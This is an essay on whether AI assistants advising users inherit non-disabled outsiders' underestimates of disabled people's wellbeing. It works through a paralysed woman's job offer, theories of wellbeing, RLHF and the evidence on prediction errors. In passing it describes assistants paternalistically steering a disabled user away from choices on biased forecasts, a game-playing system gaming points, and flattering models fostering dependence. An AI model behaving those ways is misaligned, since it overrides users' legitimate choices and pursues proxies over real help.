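# Whether AI systems inferring user welfare inherit outsiders' mistaken predictions of wellbeing

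## Wellbeing, disability and what an AI system can be built to follow

Outsiders, meaning people who judge life with a condition they have never lived with, usually expect life with a disability to go badly. Disabled people's self-reports are mostly more positive. Outsiders wrote most of the text and supplied most of the ratings that AI systems learn from. These systems now advise people on work, health and money, and that advice depends on some idea of what is good for the person asking. If the systems learn the outsiders' mistake, their advice can repeat it.

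Suppose a user lost the use of her legs in an accident seven months ago. A firm in another city has offered her a demanding job with better pay and long hours, a day's travel from her family and friends. She tells an AI assistant that she is inclined to accept and asks whether she should.

The answer depends partly on how well the assistant expects her life to go. If it forecasts her wellbeing over the next few years at 3 on a scale from 0 to 10, the job will look like another burden on someone who is barely coping. The assistant will dwell on fatigue and distance, suggest that she wait a year, and perhaps treat her enthusiasm as a way of avoiding grief. If it forecasts a 7, it will treat her like any other qualified person with an offer, and ask about the salary, the manager and whether the office has a lift.

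If the assistant's forecast of her wellbeing is two points too low for both staying and going, the better option still ranks higher, because the choice depends on the difference between them. A low forecast changes the advice when the error is larger for one option, for instance when the assistant assumes that paralysis would spoil most of what the new city offers but leave the strain of the job intact. It also changes the advice when it makes the assistant protective, so that the assistant gives less weight to what she says.

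Language models have produced assumptions of this kind. *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which models chose between job candidates with the same education, experience and qualifications. The models picked candidates without disabilities more often, and their explanations often included assumptions that a disabled candidate would need accommodations, could not adapt to the workplace or would struggle with creative tasks. The models, including Llama 3.2 and GPT-4o-mini, are now old, and choosing a candidate for an employer is a different task from advising the candidate. But the same assumption about adapting to work would bias the advice in her case.

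Her accident is also recent, which makes forecasting harder. The philosopher Avram Hiller summarises his review of the research on disability and wellbeing in *How Disability Affects Well-being* (Blog of the APA, 2025). People's wellbeing typically drops sharply in the early years after they acquire a disability, then recovers, though on average not fully. This partial or full recovery is called adaptation. Most disabled people still have a level of wellbeing that Hiller counts as good. If an assistant assumed that her wellbeing would stay as it was in the seventh month after her accident, it would probably underestimate her wellbeing during her years in the job. Promising her a complete return to her old level would, on average, be too optimistic.

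### Three accounts of wellbeing, and what surveys capture of each

Philosophers use "wellbeing" to mean what is ultimately good for a person, as distinct from what is useful to her or morally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of wellbeing into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories, and the job offer looks different under each.

According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain, both broadly understood. On this view, the job is good for her if her days at work feel better than her days at home would. The standard objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give people any experiences they liked without their knowing that the experiences were unreal. Many people would refuse to plug in because they want to do things, not just feel as if they are doing them.

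Desire theories meet that objection by counting how far a person actually gets what she wants, but they have to decide which desires count. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure, causes severe suffering when the user goes without it, and is free and always available. An addict satisfies a strong desire every morning, yet nobody would call the addiction a benefit. One response is to give priority to "global" desires, which are about one's life as a whole. But this has difficulty with a young monk, raised in a monastery from childhood, who is free to leave and become a cook or a gardener but stays because he has no conception of either life. To handle such cases, some theorists count only the desires a person would have with full information. The woman with the job offer is a little like the monk, since she has never lived in an unfamiliar city with a wheelchair, and neither have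 most of the people whose writing the assistant learned from.

On an objective list theory, some things, commonly including friendship, knowledge, achievement, health and autonomy, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. The job would probably add to her achievements but detract from her friendships. The theory's verdicts depend heavily on who writes the list and how narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026) describes how Martha Nussbaum, who treats every capability on her list as necessary for a flourishing life, at first included the exercise of the five senses. That ruled out flourishing for anyone blind or deaf. From about 2000 she reworded the entry as being able to use the senses, in whatever combination a person has.

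Philosophers still disagree about how much disability limits the goods on such lists. Daniel Brock thinks that serious disabilities can close off valuable activities and narrow a person's self-determination even when she is content. *Disability and the Goods of Life* (Campbell, Nyholm and Walter, 2021) finds four goods (happiness, rewarding relationships, knowledge and achievement) highly compatible with sensory, mobility, intellectual and social disabilities. This is a claim about what is possible in principle, and it leaves open how much effort or luck a particular person would need to attain those goods.

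Psychologists and statisticians usually measure something narrower than any of this. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that recommends standards for official surveys, distinguishes in *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) between how people evaluate their lives, how they feel, and whether they find what they do worthwhile. Its main question, from *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" People answer from 0 to 10. This measures life satisfaction, which the OECD intends to be a considered judgement rather than a report of current mood. Separate questions cover how much of the previous day people felt happy, worried, calm or sad.

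*The philosophy of wellbeing* (Happier Lives Institute, 2020) matches questions about momentary mood to hedonism and questions about life satisfaction to the global version of desire theory. Mostly the same things come out as good or bad for people on both measures, but a high income raises life satisfaction more than it raises mood. A better-paid job with long hours could therefore raise her reported life satisfaction and do little for her reported mood. An objective-list theory also requires facts about her health, income, safety and social ties, which neither measure covers. The OECD accordingly treats subjective wellbeing as one of several components of wellbeing.

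The OECD recommends its mood questions only for surveys of at least 2,000 people, because any one person's yesterday may have been unusual. An assistant that asks one person how yesterday went may therefore not learn how she usually feels. The life satisfaction question suits a single conversation better, though seven months after an accident her answer may also be changing.

### Impairment and barriers

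Her paralysis is an impairment, a condition of the body. A flat she cannot enter, a bus without a ramp and a manager who doubts her are barriers in her surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability* describes two models of the limits disabled people face. On the medical model these limits come mainly from their bodies, while on the social model they come from how other people have built and organised the world. The Union of the Physically Impaired against Segregation, a British campaign group, stated the social model in its strongest form in 1976: "it is society which disables physically impaired people".

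Critics object that the strong version gives too little weight to the impairment itself. Hiller's review partly supports them. He attributes some of disabled people's lower average wellbeing to prejudice and exclusion, but he also writes on the Blog of the APA that chronic pain and poor sleep matter a good deal in spinal cord injury, and that it is hard to blame those wholly on society. The World Health Organization took a middle position in 2001, defining disability as an interaction between a health condition and a person's circumstances.

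That middle course is the useful one for the job offer, because moving will not change her injury but will change nearly all the barriers, for better or worse. An assistant that attributes all of her expected loss of wellbeing to paralysis has no reason to ask about the lift, the flat or the buses, which are the parts of the forecast she can check before she decides.

### The disability paradox

The phrase comes from *The disability paradox*, a sociological study by Albrecht and Devlieger (1999). They asked why many people with serious and lasting disabilities report a good or excellent quality of life when most outside observers think their daily lives undesirable. They held semi-structured interviews with 153 disabled people, following a set of themes but leaving room for each person's own account. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said their quality of life was excellent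 or good.

In the interviews, people who rated their lives well and people who rated them poorly both pointed to the balance between body, mind and spirit, and to harmony with other people and their surroundings. This suggests why a person who had found that balance could rate her life highly even with a severe impairment, while someone who had lost it could rate hers poorly.

The 54.3% figure is a little over half, so a large minority did not describe their lives as good. Interviews with 153 people can show that the pattern exists and suggest reasons for it, but they are weak evidence of how common it is. Measuring how wrong outsiders are requires their predictions and disabled people's answers on the same scale. The prediction error is the outsider's prediction minus the disabled person's own answer. If an outsider predicts 4 and the person answers 6, the error is −2.

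Other evidence supports the same conclusion. *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?* cites an earlier study by the same team in which over 70% of stroke survivors, most of them with some remaining disability, called their health good or excellent. Health is narrower than wellbeing, but an outsider would be unlikely to guess so high a share. Across the research as a whole, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on disability and well-being concludes that disabled people rate their lives much higher than non-disabled people estimate, and on average somewhat lower than non-disabled people rate their own. Some disability scholars have cited the same studies as if this second difference did not exist.

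Not everyone accepts that there is a paradox. According to *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life*, the researcher Koch replied that social support, money, personal outlook and ways of coping could explain the high ratings. This explanation seems right but incomplete. The ratings surprise only people who assume that impairment determines how well a life goes. But their surprise is evidence that outsiders hold this assumption, which an AI system might pick up.

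### What an assistant can follow

How an assistant responds to the woman's question depends on what its developers built it to follow. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, gives a widely used list of the options. The table adapts his list to her case and adds stated preferences, which Gabriel does not list separately.

| What the assistant follows | Meaning | With the job offer |
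|---|---|---|
| Instructions | It does what she tells it to do | She asks for a yes or a no and gets one word |
| Expressed intentions | It does what she means by the instruction | It sees that she wants help in deciding, and sets out the considerations |
| Stated preferences | It goes by what she says she wants | She says she wants the job, so it helps her to take it |
| Revealed preferences | It goes by what her behaviour shows she prefers | She has always lived near her family, so it favours staying |
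| Informed preferences | It goes by what she would want if rational and informed | It estimates what she would choose if she knew how the new life would turn out |
| Interests | It does what is best for her, objectively speaking | It works out which option is better for her and steers her towards it |

Following instructions literally fails in well-known ways. Gabriel describes a program that learned to play a boat-racing game for points and went in circles collecting them without ever finishing the race. Intentions are a better guide, but both intentions and stated preferences can be based on bad information.

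Revealed preferences suit her case especially badly. As Gabriel notes, many sets of goals can explain the same behaviour. Behaviour is informative only about choices people have actually faced, and nearly all of this woman's behaviour predates the accident. Gabriel also worries, following the economist Amartya Sen, that people with few opportunities may come to want less because they have got used to having little. Philosophers call these adaptive preferences, and some discount them. Discounting disabled people's preferences in this way is contentious because it gives outsiders a reason to set aside testimony that contradicts them.

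To follow her informed preferences, the assistant has to correct what she says for what she does not know. She does not know what her life will be like in three years, so the assistant must forecast it, and a forecast that underestimates her wellbeing will yield the wrong "informed" choice. Similarly, an interest that another person or an AI system infers for her is only as good as the beliefs behind it. Gabriel thinks that people disagree relatively little about the core elements of wellbeing. He may be right about shelter and friendship, but outsiders and disabled people do disagree about whether a paralysed person can have a good life.

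Even a correct inference about a user's welfare would not settle what the assistant may do with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on well-being points out that someone can hold a demanding view of what is good for people and still oppose all paternalism, meaning interference with people's choices for their own good. Gabriel prefers that the system follow moral principles that combine a person's own direction with limits on what the system may do.

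### How a system learns from people's choices

Much of an assistant's behaviour comes from preference learning, training a model on people's choices between possible outputs, rather than from developers writing in one of these targets directly. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes the most common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, some version of which many leading assistants used at the time.

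Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts with a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. The model generates two answers to the same request, and a paid rater picks the better one. After many such choices, the developers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict them. It scores each answer, giving higher scores to the sort raters tend to pick. The developers can then train the language model further, using the score as its reward, without having to write down what a good answer is. The language model gradually produces more of the answers that score well.

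Suppose the request is the woman's question about the job. One answer gently urges her to give herself time. The other asks what she hopes to get from the work and whether the office is accessible. A rater who pictures paralysis as misery may well find the first answer kinder and choose it. The rater won't live with the decision or learn how it turned out. So the reward model learns which of two texts a rater prefers, and that may not match what the user wants, let alone what would be good for her.

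*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* notes that raters sometimes lack the expertise to judge an answer. The concern is usually about technical subjects, but it also applies to knowing what life is like some years after a spinal injury, which few raters do. Developers also tend to average the ratings, so a handful of raters with first-hand knowledge would carry little weight.

Some methods need fewer human choices. In constitutional AI, people write a set of rules, and a language model uses them to criticise and revise its own answers. The model then compares pairs of answers, and its choices replace a human rater's in training the model that gives the scores. In the case of the woman with the job offer, a language model would judge which answer is better, using what it learned about paralysis from people's writing.

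## Three views on what an AI system should follow

A paid rater or language model comparing the two answers needs some idea of what makes one better for the woman with the job offer. On the stated-preference view, the assistant should go by what she says she wants. On the inferred-interest view, it should go by its own estimate of what would be good for her. On the self-report view, it should treat the self-reports of people who live with paralysis as its main evidence about how her life may go, and leave the choice to her. Most of the writers whose premises support these views don't draw the full conclusion, often for good reasons.

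### The stated-preference view

1. An adult usually knows more about her own life, and about what matters to her, than anyone advising her.
2. Outsiders have a record of misjudging life with a disability, and of discounting disabled people who tell them so.
3. Overriding a person's stated preference because of a guess about her own good is paternalistic, and doing that to a competent adult requires a strong justification.
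4. A guess that draws on outsiders' beliefs about disability is too unreliable to provide one.

Therefore the assistant should go by what the user says she wants.

In *What's Wrong with “You Say You're Happy, but ... ” Reasoning?*, Marsh (2019) imagines a deaf woman, Anita, who says that she is happy and values being deaf. She is better placed to know this than a stranger who pictures her life as a nightmare. Marsh thinks her experience is weaker evidence when she compares her life with one she has never lived. He is confident that he would have been less happy as a lawyer in Australia than he is as a philosopher in Minnesota, but he admits he probably doesn't know this.

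The job offer requires that kind of comparison. The woman knows whether she enjoys demanding work and how much she would miss her friends. She has not lived in the new city or spent a second year at home after the accident, so she knows less about how either would turn out. The assistant has not experienced either one, so the argument still has force.

The philosopher Ron Amundson uses the name "Standard View" for the assumption that disability typically makes a life go worse. In *Disability, Ideology, and Quality of Life* (2005), he argues that this assumption biases biomedical ethics against disabled people because it attributes disadvantages to their bodies that the social model attributes to barriers in society. He discusses health care, which disabled people receive less of when others judge their quality of life to be low. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on disability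 and well-being also links the assumption to the denial of life-saving treatment to disabled infants. A low prediction of someone's wellbeing can do serious harm when the person making it controls what they receive.

Outsiders can also explain away disabled people's reports that contradict their forecasts. Peter Ubel, who studies how patients rate their lives, describes an example in *In the Literature* (2005). He had presented evidence that people with chronic illness and disability report being about as happy as healthy people, a closer match than Hiller's later review supports. He had also conceded that patients get some things wrong, such as how often they have extremely good or bad moods. A leader of his health institution then congratulated him on showing "just how deep these people's denial runs". On this reasoning, no self-report could have changed the leader's mind, because low ratings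 would confirm that disabled people are unhappy and high ratings would be dismissed as denial.

The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker too little credibility, as when a police officer disbelieves someone because he is black. Elizabeth Barnes applies the idea to disability in her *Precis of The Minority Body*, a summary of her 2016 book. She thinks people tend to commit this injustice when they dismiss disabled people's positive accounts of their lives as adaptive preferences. She also argues, in a passage Marsh quotes, that common sense is weak evidence about disability because it has been wrong about such groups before. In the 1950s most people thought it common sense that being gay was worse than being straight, and Europeans in the 1200s probably thought the same about being female.

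Marsh accepts much of this but distinguishes three claims a disabled person might make. If she says that she is happy and values being disabled, refusing to believe her seems unjust. If she says that her disability does not make her worse off, or would not in a just society, others should usually take this seriously but can have fair grounds for doubt. For example, they might reasonably wonder how someone blind from birth could compare her life with a sighted person's. If she says that disabled people in general are no worse off than others, her own experience gives her little authority, because other disabled people disagree.

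The woman's statements to the assistant are mostly of the first sort: she says that she is managing well and likes the sound of the job. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, people should judge such statements by the standards they apply to what someone says after other large changes, such as moving to another country or having a child. An assistant applies a double standard if it accepts "I'd be happy there" from an applicant who walks but questions it from a wheelchair user. It is unclear whether a language model can be prejudiced in Fricker's sense, but the wheelchair user would lose credibility either way.

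However, the argument from discounted testimony is about being believed, and an assistant could believe everything the woman says about her life and still think the job is a bad one. In *'You Say You're Happy, but…'* (2008), Sara Goering recommends that bioethicists presume disabled people's claims to be true and discuss impairment and disadvantage with them openly. This advice supports relying on self-reports more directly than it supports doing whatever a user asks. The case for the stated-preference view also requires the premise about paternalism, which would apply equally to a user with no disability.

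### The inferred-interest view

1. People sometimes want things that harm them or others, and people who have had little may want too little.
2. Preferences are not basic. People construct them from reasons and values, and can do so badly.
3. What pleases a user during a conversation is a poor guide to what will serve her over the following months and years.
4. An assistant can estimate what will serve her from evidence about what makes lives go well.

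Therefore, when its estimate conflicts with what she says she wants, the assistant should act on the estimate.

Gabriel directs his objections mainly at revealed preferences, but they also apply to stated ones. People may want what harms them because they don't know it will, because they are addicted, or because they care far too little about the future. They may also want too little, a worry Gabriel takes from Sen. And they have preferences about how others behave, even in private, some of which are malicious.

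Full information and sound reasoning would not remove all harmful preferences. Gabriel cites Hume's view that a perfectly informed and consistent person can still aim to hurt herself or someone else. An assistant that followed people's interests instead would not help users harm themselves, and would be less likely to harm others on their behalf.

Gabriel draws a more modest conclusion from this than the one above. He proposes that AI should not act in ways detrimental to human interests. This limit would stop an assistant from helping with something ruinous, but it would leave the woman free to take a tiring job far from home. However, an assistant that believed full-time work would ruin a paralysed person's health could wrongly judge that the job crosses the limit.

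#### Why preferences may not be basic

The fullest case against treating preferences as the starting point comes from Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They describe a cluster of four assumptions that they call preferentist:

- People act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, meaning the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability.
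- An AI system that serves one person should satisfy her preferences as far as it can.
- An AI system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

The most common way to infer preferences from choices uses a formula called Boltzmann rationality. The probability that a person chooses option *c* is proportional to exp(β × E[U(*c*)]). Here E[U(*c*)] is the option's expected utility for her, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. When β is 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she almost always chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

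With two options, staying and going, the formula becomes

P(stay) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β*d*)),

where *d* is the utility of staying minus the utility of going. If *d* is 1 and β is 1, she stays with a probability of 73%. If β is 3, the figure is 95%. But it is also 95% if *d* is 3 and β is 1, because only the product of the two matters. Someone who sees only her choices cannot tell a mild preference carefully acted on from a strong preference carelessly acted on. Reversing the sign of both numbers changes nothing either, so the choices also fit a person who reliably picks what she likes less. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite this problem as a reason to build in assumptions about how people reason with limited time and attention, and to give more weight to decisions people have thought about for longer.

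Even a correct value for *d* would omit her reasons. Suppose that last month she turned down a different job in another city. If she refused because the office had no lift, her choice is irrelevant to an office that has one, but if she wanted to stay near her family, it is very relevant. A system that recorded only that she preferred staying would treat the two cases alike.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options separately on each thing she cares about, weighs those evaluations against one another as far as she can, and then decides. Sometimes the weighing gives no result, as in their example of a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The job offer, which sets achievement against friendship, may be a less extreme example.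 If so, there is no right answer for an assistant to infer, which is a problem for the inferred-interest view as well as for preferentism.

They propose that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its role, such as that of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in those standards should help negotiate them. This allows an assistant to do more than match the woman's preferences, but does not require it to act on its own view of her good. What a good assistant owes a newly paralysed user would depend on the negotiation and on whether disabled people took part.

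#### Recent arguments for looking further ahead

Writers in 2025 and 2026 have focused on the difference between what users like and what is good for them. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that raters usually compare answers within a single session. The resulting reward favours agreement and reassurance, while regret or progress towards a goal appears weeks later, when hardly anyone measures it. They cite one study in which people readily took personal advice from AI assistants but their wellbeing did not improve, and another in which flattering models made users more dependent on the system and less inclined to help other people.

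In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) call the same fault short-sightedness and describe how it could harm people's thinking, relationships, emotions and sense of control over their lives. In one example, a year-long study of cancer specialists using AI, early productivity gains came with a gradual loss of expertise. A satisfaction rating after the first week would probably have missed this loss. The researchers note that training on immediate preferences is only one cause of such harms.

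*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes that assistants learn to distinguish passing wants from lasting values that users would endorse on reflection, because an assistant that serves every expressed wish will reinforce impulses that users later reject. The paper leaves open how anyone could reliably tell help based on those values from subtle manipulation.

Most of this work is about assistants that agree too readily, but the woman with the job offer risks having an assistant disagree with her for a bad reason. Anderson and colleagues want assistants to be more like a mentor who will criticise an idea, or a parent who does not give in to every request for sweets. The mentor is a reasonable model, but the parent is a poor one for a disabled adult, whom people may already be treating as a child. How much it helps to challenge users also depends on how accurate the beliefs behind the challenge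 are. If a frank assistant forecast the woman's wellbeing at 3, it would press her to turn the job down, whereas a flattering one would let her take it.

Anderson and colleagues provide some protection against this. They argue for an opt-in mode in which the user chooses whether the assistant carries out requests, thinks a problem through with her, or challenges her. The assistant has to explain any disagreement, and she can overrule it. If its explanation was that people with spinal injuries usually find full-time work too much, she could ask where it got that from. These safeguards mostly undo the conclusion that an assistant should act on its own estimate, because the user makes the final decision.

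The view still depends on the assistant's estimate being good, even if the estimate serves only as advice. Gabriel concedes that no one can observe a person's interests directly. He suggests gathering data on what people believe contributes to their wellbeing and on what makes lives go well. He also warns that inference from large amounts of human-generated data cannot by itself settle what AI should value, because the people who produced the data can be mistaken. If most of the data on paralysis came from outsiders, the assistant's estimate would be an outsider's guess, but it could be much better than hers if the data came from following paralysed people over many years.

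Even a good estimate of someone's wellbeing would not settle who has the authority to decide what is good for her. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks what should happen when an AI's assessment of a person's long-term flourishing conflicts sharply with her preferences, and whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions have the standing to define flourishing. It also asks who is accountable if a system built to promote flourishing systematically disadvantages some groups. It leaves these questions open, and they are hardest to answer for a group whose flourishing other people tend to underestimate.

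### The self-report view

1. People who live with a condition have evidence about how life with it goes that outsiders lack.
2. One person's experience is narrow, but self-reports from many people show how such lives usually go and how much they vary.
3. Knowing what would be good for someone does not by itself entitle anyone to decide for her.
4. The user knows things about herself that no survey records.

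Therefore the assistant should predict her welfare mainly from self-reports by people with her condition, tell her what those reports show, and leave the decision to her.

How much weight self-reports deserve depends partly on what wellbeing is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives them considerable weight under hedonism, because people are usually well placed to judge their own experiences, and under desire theories, although people can be wrong about whether they have got, or will get, what they want. An objective list theorist may care less about how people rate their lives, but much of what disabled people report describes their lives rather than rating them. The entry quotes Connie Panzarino, who was mostly paralysed and needed her assistants to reposition her every 20 minutes. She also ran a private therapy practice, owned her home, travelled, and took a blender out to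 dinner with friends so that she could eat lobster. Achievement and friendship are on most lists, and a reader can recognise both in her account without relying on how happy she said she was.

Such reports are especially useful to someone only seven months past her accident. Reynolds and Timpe distinguish becoming paraplegic from being paraplegic in *Disability and Social Epistemology*. The common intuition that paraplegia is horrible fits the transition, which can bring depression and suicidal thoughts, but it is a bad guide to life after adaptation. They cite research in which most wheelchair users describe the chair as a source of freedom, while outsiders tend to see it as confining. The woman has so far experienced almost nothing but the transition, so people ten years past a similar injury can tell her about the years in which she would hold the job.

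Some people treat such experience as a reason for distrust. Stramondo (2023), in *Bioethics and the Power Asymmetry Contextualizing Experience*, discusses what Nelson and colleagues call the paradox of experience, in which having lived with something counts in a moral debate about it both as an asset, because it gives access to knowledge others lack, and as a liability. Pooling many people's reports helps, since no one person's stake determines the result. Pooling does less to answer the suspicion that adaptation distorts all the reports at once, but Stramondo (2021), in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, argues that neither of the usual accounts of adaptive preferences supports such a broad claim.

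Marsh gives a further reason for collecting many reports, which is that they can support comparisons that people cannot make from their own lives alone. Anita cannot know how she would have fared as a hearing person. But if large surveys showed that people who became deaf fared as well as hearing people, she would have good grounds for thinking that she had lost little.

First-person accounts can also be negative. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, much of Barnes's evidence in *The Minority Body* is testimony from disabled people who value their experience of disability. Marsh contrasts this with other testimony, including that of Ellen Painter Dollar, who has a bone disorder and writes that she hates her disability but not her life. In a study of people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed, 58% said they would not want resuscitation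 if their hearts stopped. Not wanting resuscitation is not the same as calling their lives bad, but an assistant that had learned only from positive accounts would not expect this answer and would overestimate wellbeing, the opposite of the outsiders' mistake.

Averages can hide such differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of two life-saving operations. One always leaves the patient with moderately restricted movement in the limbs. The other causes total paralysis and severe chronic pain in 2% of cases and no harm in the rest. The average harm could be about the same, yet patients with different attitudes to risk would choose differently. An assistant that follows self-reports should therefore tell the woman how widely people's answers vary and, where the data allow, what the people who are doing badly have in common. Someone with little pain and a supportive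 employer could then judge whether she resembles them.

There are two reasons to leave the decision to her even when the data are good. The first is that knowing her interest does not entitle the assistant to enforce it. The second is moral risk. Marsh argues that when people are unsure whether a disabled person's positive account is true, acting as if it were false could be painful and deeply disrespectful if it is true. Marsh acknowledges that excessive optimism is risky too, since it could lead others to cut the support disabled people receive. An assistant can limit both risks by believing what the woman says about her life while still asking whether the new office is accessible.

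The view works least well for people who cannot report on their own lives. Goering notes that some people with profound impairments cannot say how their lives are going, and Reynolds and Timpe describe how much harder cognitive disability makes questions of testimony. If a mother asks an assistant what would be good for a son who does not speak, the assistant has to rely on her observations and his behaviour. It then depends on outsiders' judgements again, although hers are far better informed than most.

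Surveys of paralysed people are also of limited use to the woman herself. They show how satisfied paralysed people are, but she is choosing between two ways of living with paralysis. The most useful reports would come from people who moved to a new city for work soon after a spinal injury, and there may be very few of them. If so, the decision has to rest mostly on what she knows about herself.

### Four questions on which the views part

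The three views often recommend the same thing, because what a user wants is often good for her and consistent with what others in her position report. Their recommendations differ in two versions of the job offer.

| View | She wants the job, but the assistant expects her to be miserable in it | She plans to refuse, because she thinks nobody in a wheelchair could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated-preference | It helps her to accept | It helps her to write the refusal |
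| Inferred-interest | It urges her to refuse or wait | It supports the refusal if it shares her belief, and otherwise argues for the job |
| Self-report | It checks its expectation against what people with spinal injuries report, tells her what it finds, and helps her to accept if she still wants to | It tells her what wheelchair users in similar jobs report, then helps with whatever she decides |

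Which view does best depends on the answers to four questions.

1. How wrong are outsiders? If their predictions are only slightly too low, an assistant that shares their beliefs will give her much the same advice as a well-informed one, and the inferred-interest view loses its most obvious defect. If they are often wrong by two or three points on a ten-point scale, its advice could cost her the job. The size of the error may also vary between conditions, in which case an assistant could be reliable about deafness and unreliable about paralysis.

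2. Are self-reports accurate? Anyone who calls outsiders wrong is using disabled people's answers as the standard. If those answers are too high, the outsiders' error is smaller than it looks and the self-report view rests on weaker evidence. Part of this question is moral. Two people can agree that a man has become content by giving up his old ambitions, and disagree about whether his life is going well.

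3. Do models inherit the error? Besides outsiders' writing, the text they learn from includes memoirs by disabled people and the research that exposed the outsiders' mistake. A model might learn the common assumption, the correction, or both, and use one when someone asks about the research and the other when a user asks for advice. If models mostly apply the correction, the inferred-interest view could survive even if human outsiders are badly wrong.

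4. Do stated preferences escape the error? The stated-preference view assumes that by deferring to the woman an assistant avoids outsiders' beliefs about her. But she was an outsider herself until seven months ago, and her idea of what a wheelchair user can do may date from before the accident. Outsiders' beliefs can also affect which preferences people are willing to respect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the more harmful people judge a disability to be, the less likely they are to see a disabled person's request for assisted dying as a sign of impaired judgement. An assistant with the same belief might question her when she wants to accept the job and defer to her when she wants to turn it down.

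## How far outsiders' predictions differ from disabled people's reports

Emergency staff who treat new spinal cord injuries expect life afterwards to be far worse than survivors say it is. In *Quality of life following spinal cord injury* (1994), Gerhart and colleagues surveyed nurses, technicians and doctors at three trauma centres and compared their 153 replies with answers that 128 people with injuries high on the spinal cord had given in earlier research. Only 18% of the staff imagined they would be glad to be alive after a severe injury, but 92% of the survivors were glad. Similarly, 17% of the staff expected an average or better quality of life, while 86% of the survivors reported one.

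These beliefs could affect treatment. In the survey, 41% of staff thought that attempts to resuscitate people after severe spinal injuries were too aggressive, and 28% thought that a patient's future quality of life should help determine their care. Gerhart and Corbet write that 45% would want only pain relief if they were injured themselves. The survey is more than thirty years old, but the woman with the job offer may have met staff with similar views on the day of her accident.

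These differences are large, but they don't show how much the staff underestimated survivors' quality of life. If most of the staff expected it to be slightly below average and most survivors reported that it was slightly above, a small error would produce a large difference in the percentages. The survivors who answered may also have been doing better than those who died or did not take part.

### Predictions and reports on the same scale

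Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) measured how far outsiders' predictions were off for kidney failure in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*. They matched 49 dialysis patients with healthy people of the same sex and race and similar age and education. The patients spent about three hours on a dialysis machine three times a week and kept to a strict diet. For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at random times, in most cases once in each 90-minute period. At each beep, they rated how they had felt just before it, from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant), so the ratings depended very little on memory.

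The patients felt good more than bad, with an average mood of 0.70. The healthy people's average was 0.83, a difference small enough to be due to chance. At the end of the week, the healthy people read a description of life on dialysis, and most of them imagined having lived that way for at least a year. They predicted that their average mood would be −0.38, which means feeling bad more than good. The prediction error is −0.38 − 0.70 = −1.08.

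The scale is four points long, so the error is 27% of its length, or 2.7 points on a scale from 0 to 10. An error of that size could easily change an assistant's advice about the job, although mood on dialysis may be a poor guide to life satisfaction after a spinal injury. Riis and colleagues also cite a 1978 study by Sackett and Torrance that found a smaller error. Healthy people rated the quality of life of dialysis patients at 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the patients rated it at 0.56, so the healthy people's underestimate was equivalent to 1.7 points out of ten.

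Only about a third of the eligible patients agreed to take part. Those who declined reported an average mood of 0.74 on a short questionnaire, close to the volunteers' 0.70, which suggests that the volunteers weren't unusually cheerful. Scale recalibration could still explain part of the error, though Riis and colleagues doubt it. This would happen if patients called "very pleasant" what healthy people call "slightly pleasant". The patients reported about as much pain and tiredness as the healthy people, so the result may not apply to painful conditions.

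### Locked-in syndrome

Many people with locked-in syndrome communicate by moving their eyes. *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome* (Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues, 2011) sent a questionnaire to 168 members of a French patients' association. Ninety-one replied, and 65 answered enough questions to be included in the analysis. They rated their current wellbeing from −5, as bad as the worst period of their lives, to +5, as good as the best period before the syndrome.

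Forty-seven of the 65, or 72%, gave a rating of 0 or higher, and their median was +3. The other 18 had a median of −4. An assistant that predicted the overall average for everyone would be badly wrong about most of them.

The true share of happy people is probably below 72%. Bruno and colleagues point out that the unhappiest people may not have replied, that those who skipped the wellbeing questions had more pain, and that everyone needed a helper to answer. On the extreme assumption that all 103 people missing from the analysis were unhappy, the happy share would fall to 28%. The researchers also acknowledge that the happy group's reports are harder to interpret because only half of the group wanted resuscitation if their hearts stopped.

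People who had been locked in for longer were more likely to be happy. They may have adapted, or unhappy people may have died sooner. Following the same people over time helps to separate these explanations. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* describes a study that followed 39 people for six years (Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues, 2015, *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*). Nearly 75% reported a stable or improved quality of life, and the severity of their physical disability at the start did not predict their quality of life at the end. However, the study could only include people who survived to the second survey.

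Bruno and colleagues did not ask outsiders for predictions, so their study cannot show how far such predictions are off. *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023) reports that earlier studies found patients' quality of life to be better than carers and relatives assume. If so, even people who see a patient every day can underestimate how well the patient's life is going.

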